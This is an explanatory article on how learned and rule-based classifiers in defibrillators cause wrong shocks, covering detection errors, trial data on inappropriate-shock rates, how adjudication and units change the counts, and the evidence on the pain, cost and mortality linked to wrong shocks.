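# Weighing and limiting the harm when a learned classifier wrongly triggers an irreversible action

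## Classifiers that act, and what a defibrillator does

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. In a learned classifier, a training procedure fits the sorting rule to examples that experts have labeled. Most learned classifiers produce information that a person can use or ignore, but a few trigger a machine that acts physically. An automatic emergency brake slows a car, and a defibrillator sends an electric shock through a person's heart. If the classifier triggers one of these machines by mistake, the car still brakes or the person still receives the shock.

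Defibrillators are the best-documented case because doctors have been implanting them, and reading and debating their recordings, for decades. But many of these devices run on rules that engineers wrote by hand, so we can use their record to answer only some questions about learned classifiers.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A defibrillator's detector typically analyses a few seconds of heart signal at a time, called a window. A learned classifier gives each window a score, which rises as the signal more closely resembles the examples labelled "shock". If the score is above a set level, called the threshold, the machine treats the dangerous condition as present.

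*Role of artificial intelligence in defibrillators* (Brown, Conway and colleagues, 2022) describes the two kinds of learned model that matter here, random forests and neural networks. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Each tree votes, and the most common vote decides the output. The share of trees voting "shock" can serve as the score. A neural network passes the signal through layers of nodes joined by weighted connections. Training compares the network's output with the correct label and uses the error to adjust the weights.

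Either model can go wrong in two ways. In a false trigger, the machine acts when the condition that would justify the action is absent. In a missed event, the condition is present but the machine acts too late or not at all. For a defibrillator, a false trigger is an inappropriate shock, meaning one given for anything other than a life-threatening rhythm of the heart's lower chambers. Sensitivity is the share of true events that the machine detects. Specificity is the share of non-events that it does not act on. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and raising it does the reverse.

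The Avive, a public defibrillator whose detector is a neural network, gives a real example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in October 2022, and Innolitics' *Avive Automated External Defibrillator (AED) System* reproduces the agency's summary of the evidence. The manufacturer ran the detector on stored recordings, one per person. The summary gives percentages, which work back to these counts:

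| | Verdict: shock | Verdict: no shock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shockable rhythm | 371 | 4 (missed events) | 375 |
| Non-shockable rhythm | 2 (false triggers) | 528 | 530 |

Sensitivity is 371/375 (98.9%) and specificity is 528/530 (99.6%), both measured per recording. A public defibrillator analyses only a few windows in an emergency, but a device worn for weeks analyses thousands a day, so the same specificity would produce many more false positives.

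### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible if the machine cannot take back the act or if nobody can undo its consequences. A car can release its brakes after half a second, but that doesn't undo a collision if another car has already run into it. A defibrillator's shock is irreversible in both ways. The device delivers the energy within milliseconds, and the FDA's list of possible harms from the Avive includes inducing cardiac arrest by shocking a heart that still sustains a pulse.

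*Design of the DETECT project* describes a wristband that, unlike a defibrillator, only raises an alarm. It detects cardiac arrest from the loss of blood flow at the wrist and alerts the emergency services. Its designers aim for high sensitivity because they intend it for patients in whom a missed arrest is unacceptable. That choice is easier to justify than it would be for a defibrillator, because a false alarm wastes a journey and frightens someone, but the rescuers can check the patient and leave. Another learned model, a random forest described in *Clinician Preimplementation Perspectives of a Decision-Support Tool*, estimates whether a patient with an implanted defibrillator will have a dangerous rhythm within 30 days. It shows clinicians a probability and a yes-or-no alarm, and they decide on any treatment.

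Withholding the action is not a safe default, because a missed event can be as irreversible as a false trigger, and is usually more so. According to the Avive summary, survival falls by 7 to 10% for every minute between collapse and defibrillation.

### The rhythms, and what a shock does to them

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and each normal beat leaves three marks on it. A small P wave appears as the upper chambers activate. A tall, sharp QRS complex, whose peak is the R wave, follows as the lower chambers, the ventricles, activate. A rounder T wave then appears as the ventricles recover.

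Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles. Some people stay awake through it and others lose their pulse. In ventricular fibrillation (VF), the ventricles quiver chaotically and pump no blood. VF usually kills within minutes, and electrical defibrillation is the only effective therapy, according to *Computational Model for Therapy Optimization of Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator*. Supraventricular tachycardia (SVT) is a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles and rarely needs a shock. It includes atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers fire irregularly, and defibrillator specialists also use the term for the normal fast heartbeat of someone running.

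A shock activates most of the heart muscle at once, which breaks up the chaotic or circling activity and gives the heart's natural pacemaker a chance to take over again. A heart that is already beating in an orderly way has no such activity to break up, and a shock that lands while the ventricles are recovering from a beat can start VF.

The boundary between shockable and non-shockable rhythms is partly a convention. The American Heart Association's testing guidance classes coarse VF and rapid VT as shockable. It classes fine VF, which has low, faint waves, and other kinds of VT as intermediate, and sets no pass mark for them. The Avive detector called for a shock in 92.5% of 80 fine VF recordings and 86.4% of 66 recordings of other VT. The table above leaves out all 146, so its error counts depend on this classification.

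### How hand-written rules read the rhythm

Implanted defibrillators start from the rate of the ventricles. Fleeman and Aleong (2019), in *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, set out the sequence. The heart rate must first exceed a programmed limit for a programmed time. In the rate range that doctors assign to VT, the device then applies further rules to rule out SVT:

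- Onset: VT usually begins with a jump in rate, while a normal heart speeds up gradually.
- Stability: VT is usually regular, while atrial fibrillation reaches the ventricles irregularly.
- Waveform shape: beats in SVT tend to keep the shape of the patient's normal beats, and beats in VT usually lose it.

In Medtronic devices, the shape rule scores how closely each fast beat matches a stored template of the patient's normal QRS complex. If at least three of the last eight beats match, at a standard cutoff of 70%, the device withholds detection of VT. Lowering the cutoff prevents more wrong shocks but also makes the device miss more true VT. Like a learned classifier, this hand-written rule has a score and a threshold, but it isn't trained. Devices with a second lead in the upper chambers can also compare the rates of the upper chambers and the ventricles, and a faster ventricular rate points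 to VT.

In the very fast range reserved for VF, many devices skip these extra rules, and rate alone then decides.

### Four devices, and who can stop them

The transvenous implanted defibrillator has a lead that runs through a vein into the heart, where it picks up the heart's electrical signal at close range. It can often end ventricular tachycardia (VT) with a burst of rapid pacing, without a shock. The patient has no button to refuse a shock, and stopping the device requires a clinician with a programmer or a magnet.

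The subcutaneous defibrillator has no parts inside the heart or veins. Guarracini, Preda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Subcutaneous Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator* that surgeons place the generator under the skin at the side of the chest and run the lead alongside the breastbone. This avoids many of the complications of leads in veins. However, the signal resembles a surface ECG, and the device cannot pace a patient out of VT, so a shock is its only treatment for a fast rhythm. The shock is also larger, at 80 joules compared with 40 for the transvenous kind. Here too, the patient cannot cancel it. For a series of wrong shocks, the *State‐of‐the‐art consensus on non‐transvenous implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator therapy* recommends placing up to two magnets over the device.

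A wearable defibrillator protects people for a limited period, often while doctors decide whether they need an implant. The most widely used model, the LifeVest, reads the heart's electrical signal through four electrodes on the skin. *Multiparameter Monitoring with a Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator* gives its preset limits as 150 beats per minute for VT and 200 for VF. Above these limits, the program checks stability, onset and QRS shape, much as an implant does. Before a shock, the LifeVest vibrates, sounds a siren and warns bystanders by voice, and a wearer who is conscious can hold the shock back by pressing a response button, as *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* describes.

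Public automated external defibrillators (AEDs) are installed in places such as airports and schools. The FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* distinguishes semi-automated models, which prompt the user to press a button to deliver the shock, from fully automated ones, which deliver it without the user's intervention. The Avive is fully automated, but gives an audible warning before the shock. Before any AED can analyse a heart rhythm, a bystander must find a person who is unresponsive and not breathing normally, and attach the pads. An implanted or wearable device monitors people during sleep and everyday activities without this prior check, and nearly all of the signal it analyses is harmless.

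### Where detection goes wrong

In transvenous devices, SVT causes most of the wrong shocks. Each rule can misclassify SVT as VT. Atrial fibrillation looks more regular as it gets faster, so at high rates the stability rule may classify it as VT. Some SVTs start abruptly, so the onset rule misclassifies them too.

A defibrillator can also err by counting the wrong signal, which cardiologists call oversensing. *T Wave Oversensing* (Francis, 2010) compares this to a bedside monitor that beeps twice per heartbeat because the T wave is tall and sharp, so it displays too high a rate and signals a tachycardia that does not exist. An implanted defibrillator that double-counts in this way may deliver a shock. Subcutaneous devices are more prone to this because their signal resembles a surface ECG. *Early Experience with the Subcutaneous ICD* reports an early trial in which 41 patients received inappropriate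 therapy. The cause was oversensing, mostly of T waves, in 25 of them, and SVT in the other 16, whose heart rates were in the fast range where the device decides by rate alone.

P waves can cause the same trouble. *Inappropriate shock caused by P wave oversensing in an entirely subcutaneous ICD* (Mulder, Maass and Blaauw, 2018) describes a 28-year-old woman who had cycled home, felt short of breath and then felt a bang and an intense burning behind her breastbone. The enlarged upper chambers of her heart produced large P waves. The device counted these as well as the QRS complexes, so the rate it calculated reached its shock zone. Her doctors manually selected a different sensing direction and switched on a filter. In an exercise test afterwards, the device counted correctly up to 130 beats per minute.

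Some of the signal comes from outside the heart. Chest muscles produce electrical activity, mains equipment leaks interference, and a broken lead or loose electrode adds noise that a program can count as very fast beats. Fleeman and Aleong cite a study of 1,570 inappropriate shocks from implanted devices in which noise, artefact and oversensing accounted for 8.5%. Of those episodes, 57% came from external noise, 28% from the connection between lead and device, and 8% from muscle. According to the Swiss registry paper *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, wearables are more prone to artefacts because they read through the skin.

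The mix of errors seems to depend on where the electrodes are placed. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reported 74 episodes of inappropriate shock with a newer extravascular implant, whose lead lies outside both the heart and the veins. Non-cardiac signals caused 30 of them, P waves 23, supraventricular rhythms 19, and T waves only one.

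### What rule-based devices can teach about learned ones

Hand-written rules still decide when mainstream implanted defibrillators and the LifeVest deliver a shock. Learned models have entered through external devices. In early 2022, Brown and colleagues judged that limited processing power was holding advanced models back from AEDs. The FDA approved the Avive AED a few months after their review appeared. In April 2025 it approved the Jewel, a wearable patch whose detector is a random forest, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025). Outsiders cannot easily compile a complete list of devices that use learned models, because manufacturers treat their detection programs as proprietary. Researchers are also trying learned models in supporting roles. In *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*, Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026)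 use one to remove chest-compression noise from the signal before an FDA-approved algorithm classifies it.

The heart receives the same current whichever kind of program triggers the shock, so much of the data gathered over decades on how shocks affect people also applies to learned devices. Comparisons should account for energy and circumstances, since a 40-joule shock from inside the heart differs from the 150 joules that the Avive and the Jewel send through the chest wall, and a cyclist is in a different situation from someone who has already collapsed.

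Gates should also reduce wrong actions by learned classifiers, though the size of the effect may differ. A gate is a condition, besides the classifier's output, that must hold before the machine acts, such as a compulsory wait. Randomised trials with implanted defibrillators found that longer waits reduced wrong shocks. A wait prevents wrong actions when the error passes quickly, whatever caused it. How many it prevents with a learned model depends on how long that model's errors last, which trials of rule-based devices can't measure.

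The largest gap concerns unfamiliar signals. An engineer can read the stability rule and predict that it will fail on very fast atrial fibrillation, and the 28-year-old cyclist's doctors could find the double count in the recording and correct it by changing a setting. A random forest or neural network has no comparable rule to inspect. Its behaviour depends on its training examples, and a model that has overfitted, or follows those examples too closely, can do well on them and badly on new ones. Brown and colleagues found that many studies used recordings from portable heart monitors, which are less noisy than signals from real arrests outside hospital, and that researchers had tested the reviewed models only on computers, not in simulated AED use.

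They also describe a smartwatch app that uses a neural network to detect atrial fibrillation. In one study, the network could not interpret 57 of the recordings, but clinicians who read those recordings found every case of atrial fibrillation among them. A doctor can review an unclear signal from the app, but a fully automatic defibrillator has to classify such a signal on its own, and if it can't, the patient gets no shock.

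## Counting how often the device acts wrongly

The number of wrong actions depends on how many verdicts a device gives, as well as on its specificity. A detector that classifies every 5-second window gives 12 verdicts a minute, 17,280 a day and 518,400 in a 30-day month. If the wearer's heart stays in harmless rhythms all month, a detector with 99% specificity gives 5,184 false verdicts. At the Avive's 99.6%, there would be about 2,000. A detector would need a specificity of about 99.9998% to give only one false verdict a month.

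A device that people wear all day normally waits for a verdict to repeat before it acts, so a single false verdict does not trigger it. The 5,184 false windows add up to 7.2 hours of signal, and specificity is 99% however they are distributed over the month. If they are scattered at random, few will be next to each other, and the wait will keep most of them from triggering the device. If they all come from one evening of atrial fibrillation, they form an unbroken run, and the device will trigger even if it waits a few more windows.

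### The share of actions that are justified

Patients and doctors also want to know how likely it is that a given shock was necessary. Calculating this requires the rate of true events (r), the sensitivity (Se) and the rate of false triggers (f). Both rates are per 100 person-years, where a person-year is one person using the device for a year.

justified share = (r × Se) / (r × Se + f)

Statisticians call this the positive predictive value. Suppose a device detects 99% of true events and gives three wrong shocks per 100 person-years:

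| True events per 100 person-years | Right shocks | Wrong shocks | Justified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 3 | 77% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3 | 25% |

The rows describe the same device and differ only in the danger to its users. Exercise, muscle noise and harmless fast rhythms cause wrong shocks in every row. In practice f also varies between groups, since some patients have more atrial fibrillation than others.

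The calculation also works per episode. Ruiz-Granell, Dovellini and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithm-based reduction of inappropriate defibrillator shock*, studied PARAD+, a set of hand-written rules that separates ventricular from supraventricular rhythms in implanted defibrillators. They cite an earlier review of 10,000 fast-rhythm episodes, in which PARAD+ had a specificity of 94% and a positive predictive value of 79.3%. Those two figures imply that roughly a fifth of the episodes were ventricular. If only one in twenty had been, fewer than half of the episodes the rules called ventricular would have been so. The 94% is also a much better result than the 99% in the window example, because it covers only fast rhythms, while the 99% covers every five-second window of the day, including the quiet ones.

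Doctors implant defibrillators for secondary prevention in people who have already had a dangerous rhythm, and for primary prevention in people who are only at risk of one. The primary-prevention group has fewer true events, and the share of its shocks that are appropriate is often lower. *Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Therapy in Patients With Transposition of the Great Arteries* reviews people born with the heart's two main arteries swapped. Three times as many patients had an appropriate shock as an inappropriate one in the secondary-prevention group, but only half as many did in the primary-prevention group. The secondary-prevention group had only 43 patients. A smaller share of them received inappropriate shocks (11% against 19%), so the difference in true events doesn't explain the whole gap. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, the primary-prevention group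 had no appropriate shocks, while inappropriate shocks followed a similar course in both groups.

*Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up* (Friedman, Murgatroyd and colleagues, 2024) reports on 299 people followed for an average of 30.6 months in the Pivotal study, the main trial before approval. About four-fifths had the device for primary prevention. The device gave shocks in 44 episodes that justified treatment and in 135 that didn't, so treatment was justified in about a quarter of the shocked episodes. This share excludes 38 dangerous episodes that the device treated with pacing alone.

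### One result in several units

ISIS-ICD, the trial that Ruiz-Granell and colleagues ran, shows how much the choice of unit matters. It analysed 993 patients in seven countries whose implants used PARAD+, and followed them for a median of 552 days. Besides stability, onset and the relation between the chambers, the rules check which chamber started the acceleration when their beats match one to one. Reviewers identified 41 wrong shocks in 14 patients. The first three rows below are the trial's own figures, and the last two convert the third:

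| Unit | Wrong shocks in ISIS-ICD |
|---|---|
| Patients with at least one within two years | 1.9% |
| Patients with at least one, per 100 person-years | 1.0 |
| Shocks per 100 person-years | 2.9 |
| Shocks per patient-month | 0.0024, or one in about 410 patient-months |
| Shocks per 5-second window | one in about 217 million windows |

The last row is only for scale, since these implants don't work in 5-second windows. It shows how far a window specificity of 99% is from an implanted device's record.

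Wrong shocks outnumber the patients who receive them because some patients receive many. In ISIS-ICD, two patients with broken leads received 18 of the 41 wrong shocks. Only eight occurred because PARAD+, the device's rhythm classifier, misclassified a supraventricular rhythm. External noise or an unidentified cause accounted for the rest. A count of wrong shocks therefore measures the whole device, including its leads, and not just the classifier.

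Most papers report the share of patients who have had a first wrong shock by a certain date, usually estimated with the Kaplan-Meier method, which accounts for patients who leave the study early. This share grows with time, but not proportionally. In the Pivotal study it was 9.8% at one year and 17.5% at three, because most first wrong shocks came within six months of implantation. Tripling the one-year figure would have overstated the three-year figure, and dividing the three-year figure by three would have understated the first year's.

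Counting episodes instead of patients can even reverse a comparison of right and wrong actions. In the Enlighten registry, described in *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, 5.9% of patients had a first appropriate shock within a year and 7.1% had a first inappropriate one. When counted by episode, with pacing included, the device treated 237 episodes appropriately and 107 inappropriately, so 69% of treatments were appropriate. A patient who has one true ventricular tachycardia often has more, and the 237 episodes came from only 55 patients.

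Some figures count needed and mistaken shocks together, so they don't measure how often the device acts wrongly. For example, *Assessment of Antitachycardia Pacing in Primary Prevention Patients* (Schuger, Joung and colleagues, 2024) reports a total shock burden, counting both kinds, of 12.3 and 14.9 per 100 patient-years in the trial's two arms.

### Who decides that a shock was wrong

A defibrillator stores the heart signal from around the time of each shock. In adjudication, specialists read that recording and name the rhythm. ISIS-ICD used three independent electrophysiologists (cardiologists who specialise in heart rhythm), and two had to agree on a verdict.

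For 59 of the 188 shocks in ISIS-ICD, the recording was missing and the reviewers gave no verdict. The main analysis counted patients without a verdict as having received no wrong shock, which gave a rate of 1.0 patients per 100 person-years. A worst-case analysis counted them as having received one, which raised the rate to 2.1. The share of shocks that were justified could be anywhere from 47% to 78%, depending on how many of the 59 were justified.

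Studies also differ in how they settle disagreements between reviewers. In *Clinical significance of precedent asymptomatic non-sustained ventricular tachycardias on subsequent ICD interventions*, two electrophysiologists judged each case, and a third joined if they disagreed. *Temporal evolution of clinical event risk after primary-prevention ICD implantation* counted a therapy as appropriate only if both reviewers did, so each split decision lowered the count of justified actions. Ruiz-Granell and colleagues do not report how often their reviewers disagreed. Friedman and colleagues mention that several events in the Pivotal study needed a second adjudication.

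The definitions differ too. Suppose a patient is in a VT too slow for the device to treat, but the device double-counts the beats and gives a shock. PRAETORIAN, a randomised trial of subcutaneous against transvenous devices, counted this as appropriate because the rhythm was VT. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* would count it as inappropriate because the rhythm did not meet the device's programmed criteria. *Risk prediction of inappropriate implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy using machine learning* defines inappropriate therapy as therapy for atrial arrhythmias, so its definition does not cover a shock caused by muscle noise during a normal heartbeat.

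The count also depends on where one episode ends. PRAETORIAN merged wrong therapies less than five minutes apart into one episode. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy*, which studied justified therapies, merged all those within 24 hours. Four shocks an hour apart count as four episodes under the five-minute rule and one under the 24-hour rule.

### Rates from the early trials to 2026

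All the implants in these studies classify rhythms with hand-written rules. Fleeman and Aleong report that up to 13 to 17% of patients received wrong shocks in the era of the large early trials, including MADIT II. They also cite a pooled analysis of 16 trials published between 2002 and 2015, covering 14,696 patient-years, that found a wrong-shock rate of 6.4% a year, which fell over time.

*Evolution of extravascular implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy for ventricular arrhythmias* reports that 13.1% of patients with subcutaneous defibrillators had received inappropriate shocks at one year in an early trial of 321 patients. In EFFORTLESS, a registry of 985 patients, the rate was 11.7% at three years and 16.9% at five. *Subcutaneous defibrillator (S-ICD)* reports a one-year rate of 3.1% in the later UNTOUCHED study, and 2.4% with the newest model.

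The fall is probably real, but its size is hard to estimate from these numbers because the studies enrolled different kinds of patients and doctors set the devices differently. In the table, the results for MADIT-RIT, a trial of device settings, come from the comparison in Ruiz-Granell and colleagues, and its settings come from NEJM Clinician. The details of PRAETORIAN come from *Inappropriate Therapy and Shock Rates Between the Subcutaneous and Transvenous Implantable Cardiac Defibrillator* (Olde Nordkamp, Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues, 2024).

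| Study and device | Patients | Lowest rate treated, in beats per minute | Patients with a wrong shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADIT-RIT, transvenous, conventional settings | 1,500 in three arms, all primary prevention | 170, after 2.5 seconds | 6% at 1.4 years |
| MADIT-RIT, cautious settings | as above | 200, or 170 after 60 seconds | 3% at 1.4 years |
| ISIS-ICD, transvenous | 993, mostly primary prevention | 150, with PARAD+ | 1.9% at 2 years |
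| PRAETORIAN, transvenous | 423, mixed | about 182 | 4.1% at 1 year, 7.3% at 4 |
| PRAETORIAN, subcutaneous | 426, mixed | 180 | 4.8% at 1 year, 9.7% at 4 |
| UNTOUCHED, subcutaneous | 1,111 with weak hearts, all primary prevention | 200 | 3.1% at 1 year |
| Enlighten, extravascular | 706 with device data, a third secondary prevention | 188 for 30 of 40 beats by default, adjustable | 7.1% at 1 year |

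ISIS-ICD has the lowest rate of wrong shocks in the table, although its devices could treat the slowest rhythms. The devices' detection rules may explain this, but the trial also excluded people with permanent atrial arrhythmias, who are especially prone to wrong shocks. MicroPort, which makes the devices, funded the study and employed two of its authors. Two sudden deaths may also have been due to untreated VT or VF. A detector that withholds shocks too readily can have a low rate of wrong shocks but miss dangerous rhythms.

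Age also matters. Earlier studies of subcutaneous devices had linked youth and inherited heart disease to wrong shocks, and patients averaged 49 years old in Enlighten and 67 in ISIS-ICD. In *Midterm Efficacy of SubcutAneous Implantable CardioVErter‐Defibrillator in ≤ 18 Year‐Old CHILDREN*, 28.4% of patients had inappropriate therapy over a median of 70 months. Rates can also differ widely for the same model. According to the Enlighten paper, one-year rates with the latest subcutaneous device range from 2.4% in UNTOUCHED to 8.5% in MODULAR ATP, a trial that also included people who had already had a dangerous rhythm.

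Wrong shocks from the extravascular device at one year fell from 9.8% in the Pivotal study to 7.1% in Enlighten, after Medtronic added software called Smart Sense to stop the device counting P waves. Although this 28% drop is close to the 29% that a simulation on the Pivotal recordings had predicted, wrong shocks from P waves fell only from 3.4% to 2.8%, which accounts for less than a quarter of the improvement. The other possible explanations given in the paper are more experienced surgeons, different patients and changes in programming, and a registry without a control group can't separate their effects.

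### PRAETORIAN: equal totals, different errors

Random assignment removes many of these problems. The PRAETORIAN trial, funded by Boston Scientific, randomly assigned 849 patients to a subcutaneous or a transvenous device between 2011 and 2017, prescribed similar settings for both, and followed the patients for a median of 49 months. The analysis by Olde Nordkamp and colleagues covers wrong bursts of pacing as well as wrong shocks.

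| | Subcutaneous | Transvenous |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with any wrong therapy | 42 | 42 |
| Patients with a wrong shock | 41 | 29 |
| Episodes of wrong therapy | 81 | 89 |
| Wrong shocks | 124 | 130 |
| Wrong bursts of pacing | 1 | 124 |
| Episodes due to SVT | 25 | 83 |
| Episodes due to miscounted heart signals | 40 | 6 |
| Episodes due to signals from outside the heart | 17 | 0 |

One subcutaneous episode had two causes. The two types of device acted wrongly in the same number of patients, but 13 of the transvenous patients received only pacing. The shock totals are close partly because one transvenous patient received 54 of that group's 130 shocks.

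In PRAETORIAN, the hazard ratio for a first wrong shock was 1.43, so the rate was 43% higher with the subcutaneous device. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.89 to 2.3, which is compatible with equal rates. *Subcutaneous versus transvenous implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, a review that reran its searches in September 2026, reports a pooled analysis of individual patients from PRAETORIAN and a second trial, ATLAS, in which the ratio was 1.61 (interval 1.06 to 2.45). The lack of a significant difference in PRAETORIAN alone is therefore weak evidence that the two devices give wrong shocks at equal rates.

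Two flaws in the trial could exaggerate that gap. Transvenous devices with frequent episodes ran out of storage, so some of their wrong therapies probably went uncounted. Most of the subcutaneous devices were an early model without SMART Pass, which filters out T waves. Of the 41 patients with a subcutaneous device who received a wrong shock, 29 had no access to the filter at the time, and T waves caused the shock in 17 of those 29.

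The causes differed sharply between the two groups. Supraventricular tachycardia (SVT) accounted for 93% of the episodes in the transvenous group. Six episodes in that group were miscounts, and four of those came from one patient who had switched to a subcutaneous device but was still counted in the originally assigned group. In the subcutaneous group, T waves played a part in 39 of the 40 episodes of miscounting.

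This also changes which remedy is likely to work. At the start of wrong therapy, the true heart rate averaged 147 beats per minute in the subcutaneous group and 189 in the transvenous group. Double counting can turn 147 into a detected rate far above 200, so raising the limit to 200 would prevent fewer of those errors. Among patients with wrong shocks, about a third of the subcutaneous group had an episode with a detected rate below 200, compared with 55% of the transvenous group.

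Eight of the 254 wrong shocks and two of the wrong pacing bursts set off a ventricular arrhythmia, the kind of rhythm the device is meant to stop. This happened in six patients. Seven of the ten arrhythmias ended on their own.

About half of the patients who had one wrong shock later had another. Clinicians intervened after the first in 28 of the 41 patients with subcutaneous devices, mostly by reprogramming the device, and in 19 of the 29 with transvenous devices, mostly by changing medication. Wrong shocks from the same cause recurred less often in the patients they treated (P = 0.046). After reprogramming alone, shocks recurred in 4 of 17 patients with subcutaneous devices and 1 of 6 with transvenous devices. After a change of medication, they recurred in 2 of 5 patients with subcutaneous devices and 4 of 9 with transvenous devices. None of the six patients who had an operation or another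 invasive procedure had a recurrence.

These groups are small, and clinicians chose whom to treat and how, so we can't rank the remedies from these figures. But the figures suggest that the total number of wrong shocks partly reflects how quickly someone reads the recording and corrects the cause. The share of patients with a first wrong shock depends less on that response, so it better measures how the device behaves as delivered. However, it counts the patient who received 54 wrong shocks the same as a patient who received one.

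## Estimating the harm of a wrong shock and of a missed arrest

Weighing wrong shocks against missed arrests requires an estimate of the harm each does. Nearly all the evidence on wrong shocks comes from people with rule-based implants. Most of the studies enrolled people with weak hearts, who often die for reasons unrelated to any shock, so it is hard to attribute the most serious claimed harm, a higher death rate, to the device.

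### Pain, fear and giving up the device

A person in VF loses consciousness within seconds, but someone who receives a wrong shock is usually awake. Fleeman and Aleong call a shock extremely uncomfortable and potentially traumatic. In MADIT II, which tested implants in people with weak hearts after a heart attack, 32 of the 83 patients who had a wrong shock had several. DiMarco explains in *Frequency of Inappropriate ICD Shocks* that a shock doesn't end a normal fast heartbeat, and the pain can keep the heart rate high, so the device shocks again.

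Studies consistently link shocks to worse mood and lower quality of life. HealthDay, a medical news service, reported that patients with implants had a lower quality of life if they had received a shock in the month before the assessment. According to *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients*, adults with wrong shocks perceived more pain than adults with only justified ones, and thought more about having the device switched off. Nobody has established whether this also holds for children. The same review links a larger number of shocks to more anxiety, depression and psychological stress.

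The size of the effect is much less certain. People who receive many shocks tend to be sicker, and illness alone can make a person anxious or depressed. The quality-of-life result is the most persuasive because it links the drop to a recent shock, although it covers justified shocks as well as wrong ones. Post-traumatic stress is even harder to attribute to shocks because many recipients have already survived a heart attack or a cardiac arrest, either of which can cause it.

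Fear of shocks can also leave people unprotected. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* describes wrong shocks as a significant barrier to patients having a defibrillator implanted. If someone refuses an implant, or has it switched off after a wrong shock, every later arrest is missed. Presumably many more people think about switching it off than do it, and the harm depends on how many do.

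### Damage to the heart and new arrhythmias

Shocks raise blood markers of heart muscle injury. They can also stun the heart, so that it contracts more weakly for a while. Toh and colleagues measured this in 50 patients whose doctors gave them a test shock while implanting a defibrillator. In patients whose hearts were already weak, pumping function dropped further for about five minutes and returned to its starting level by four hours. Their blood pressure also took longer to recover than in patients with stronger hearts.

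Such a temporary drop could kill someone whose heart barely pumps enough blood, but it can't easily explain a death several months later. The study measured planned shocks in a hospital, and a run of ten shocks at home may do more damage than a single test shock.

The best estimate of how often a wrong shock starts a new arrhythmia comes from PRAETORIAN, where 8 of 254 did (3%). The 95% interval would be about 1.5% to 6% if the shocks were independent, but some patients received many, so the true uncertainty is wider. The defibrillator can usually detect and treat the new rhythm, which gives the patient some protection.

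### Hospital care and money

A team led by Mintu Turakhia at Stanford studied the records of 10,266 people who received Medtronic implants in the United States between 2008 and 2010. Of these, 963 received a total of 1,885 shocks. AJMC, a managed-care journal, reports that a wrong shock led to an average of $4,470 in healthcare costs, compared with $5,592 for a justified one.

The two figures are close because doctors often run much the same tests after either kind of shock. According to Fleeman and Aleong, most patients had an ultrasound scan of the heart even after a wrong shock, and 51% had coronary angiography, in which a doctor threads a tube through an artery to the heart and injects dye. A wrong shock can therefore expose a patient to the risks of an invasive test.

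The team didn't assess whether this care was necessary. Some of it would probably have happened without a shock, since a patient with newly discovered atrial fibrillation needs treatment anyway. Medtronic funded the study, and the figures reflect American prices from more than a decade ago.

The rate in ISIS-ICD was 2.9 wrong shocks per 100 person-years. At $4,470 a shock, that comes to about $130 per patient per year. Shocks also drain the battery, so the device needs to be surgically replaced sooner, and it isn't clear that the $4,470 includes the cost of this.

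### The studies that link wrong shocks to death

Two trials of implants for primary prevention started the dispute over mortality. *Inappropriate implantable cardioverter-defibrillator shocks in MADIT II* (Daubert, Zareba and colleagues, 2008) followed 719 people with implants. *Prognostic Importance of Defibrillator Shocks in Patients with Heart Failure* (Poole, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) followed 811 in SCD-HeFT, a trial in people with heart failure. Johannes van Rees and colleagues then reviewed 1,544 patients given implants in Leiden, the Netherlands, between 1996 and 2006. The Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation (2011) gives the intervals for the Leiden results.

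| Study | Hazard ratio for death after a wrong shock | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MADIT II | 2.29 | about 1.1 to 4.7 |
| SCD-HeFT | 1.98 | 1.29 to 3.05 |
| Leiden, first wrong shock | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Leiden, each further wrong shock | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.7 |

A hazard ratio of 2 means that patients who have had a wrong shock die at twice the rate of otherwise similar patients who haven't. The interval for MADIT II was calculated from the p-value of 0.025. Proietti and colleagues later pooled ten studies, with nearly 200,000 patients, and found a ratio of 1.71 (1.45 to 2.02) for wrong shocks and 2.95 for justified ones. Pooling this many patients reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if sicker patients receive more wrong shocks.

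Poole and colleagues counted each patient in the no-shock group until a shock occurred, and in the shock group from then on. Otherwise, wrong shocks would have looked safer than they were, since a patient has to stay alive long enough to receive one. They also adjusted for age, heart function, walking distance and many other measurements from the start of the trial.

These steps matter because the unadjusted death rate was lower among the 87 patients who had only wrong shocks (10 deaths, 11.5%) than among the 542 who had no shocks (86 deaths, 15.9%). The patients with only wrong shocks were younger, with a median age of 54 against 61, and fewer of them had heart failure caused by narrowed coronary arteries (29% against 56%). The doubled risk therefore depends heavily on the adjustments, and on a further 54 patients who had both wrong and justified shocks.

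If the current itself does lasting damage, the risk of death should rise with the number of shocks. It did in the Leiden study, reaching 3.7 times the usual level after five wrong shocks, but in SCD-HeFT further wrong shocks did not detectably increase it (P = 0.69).

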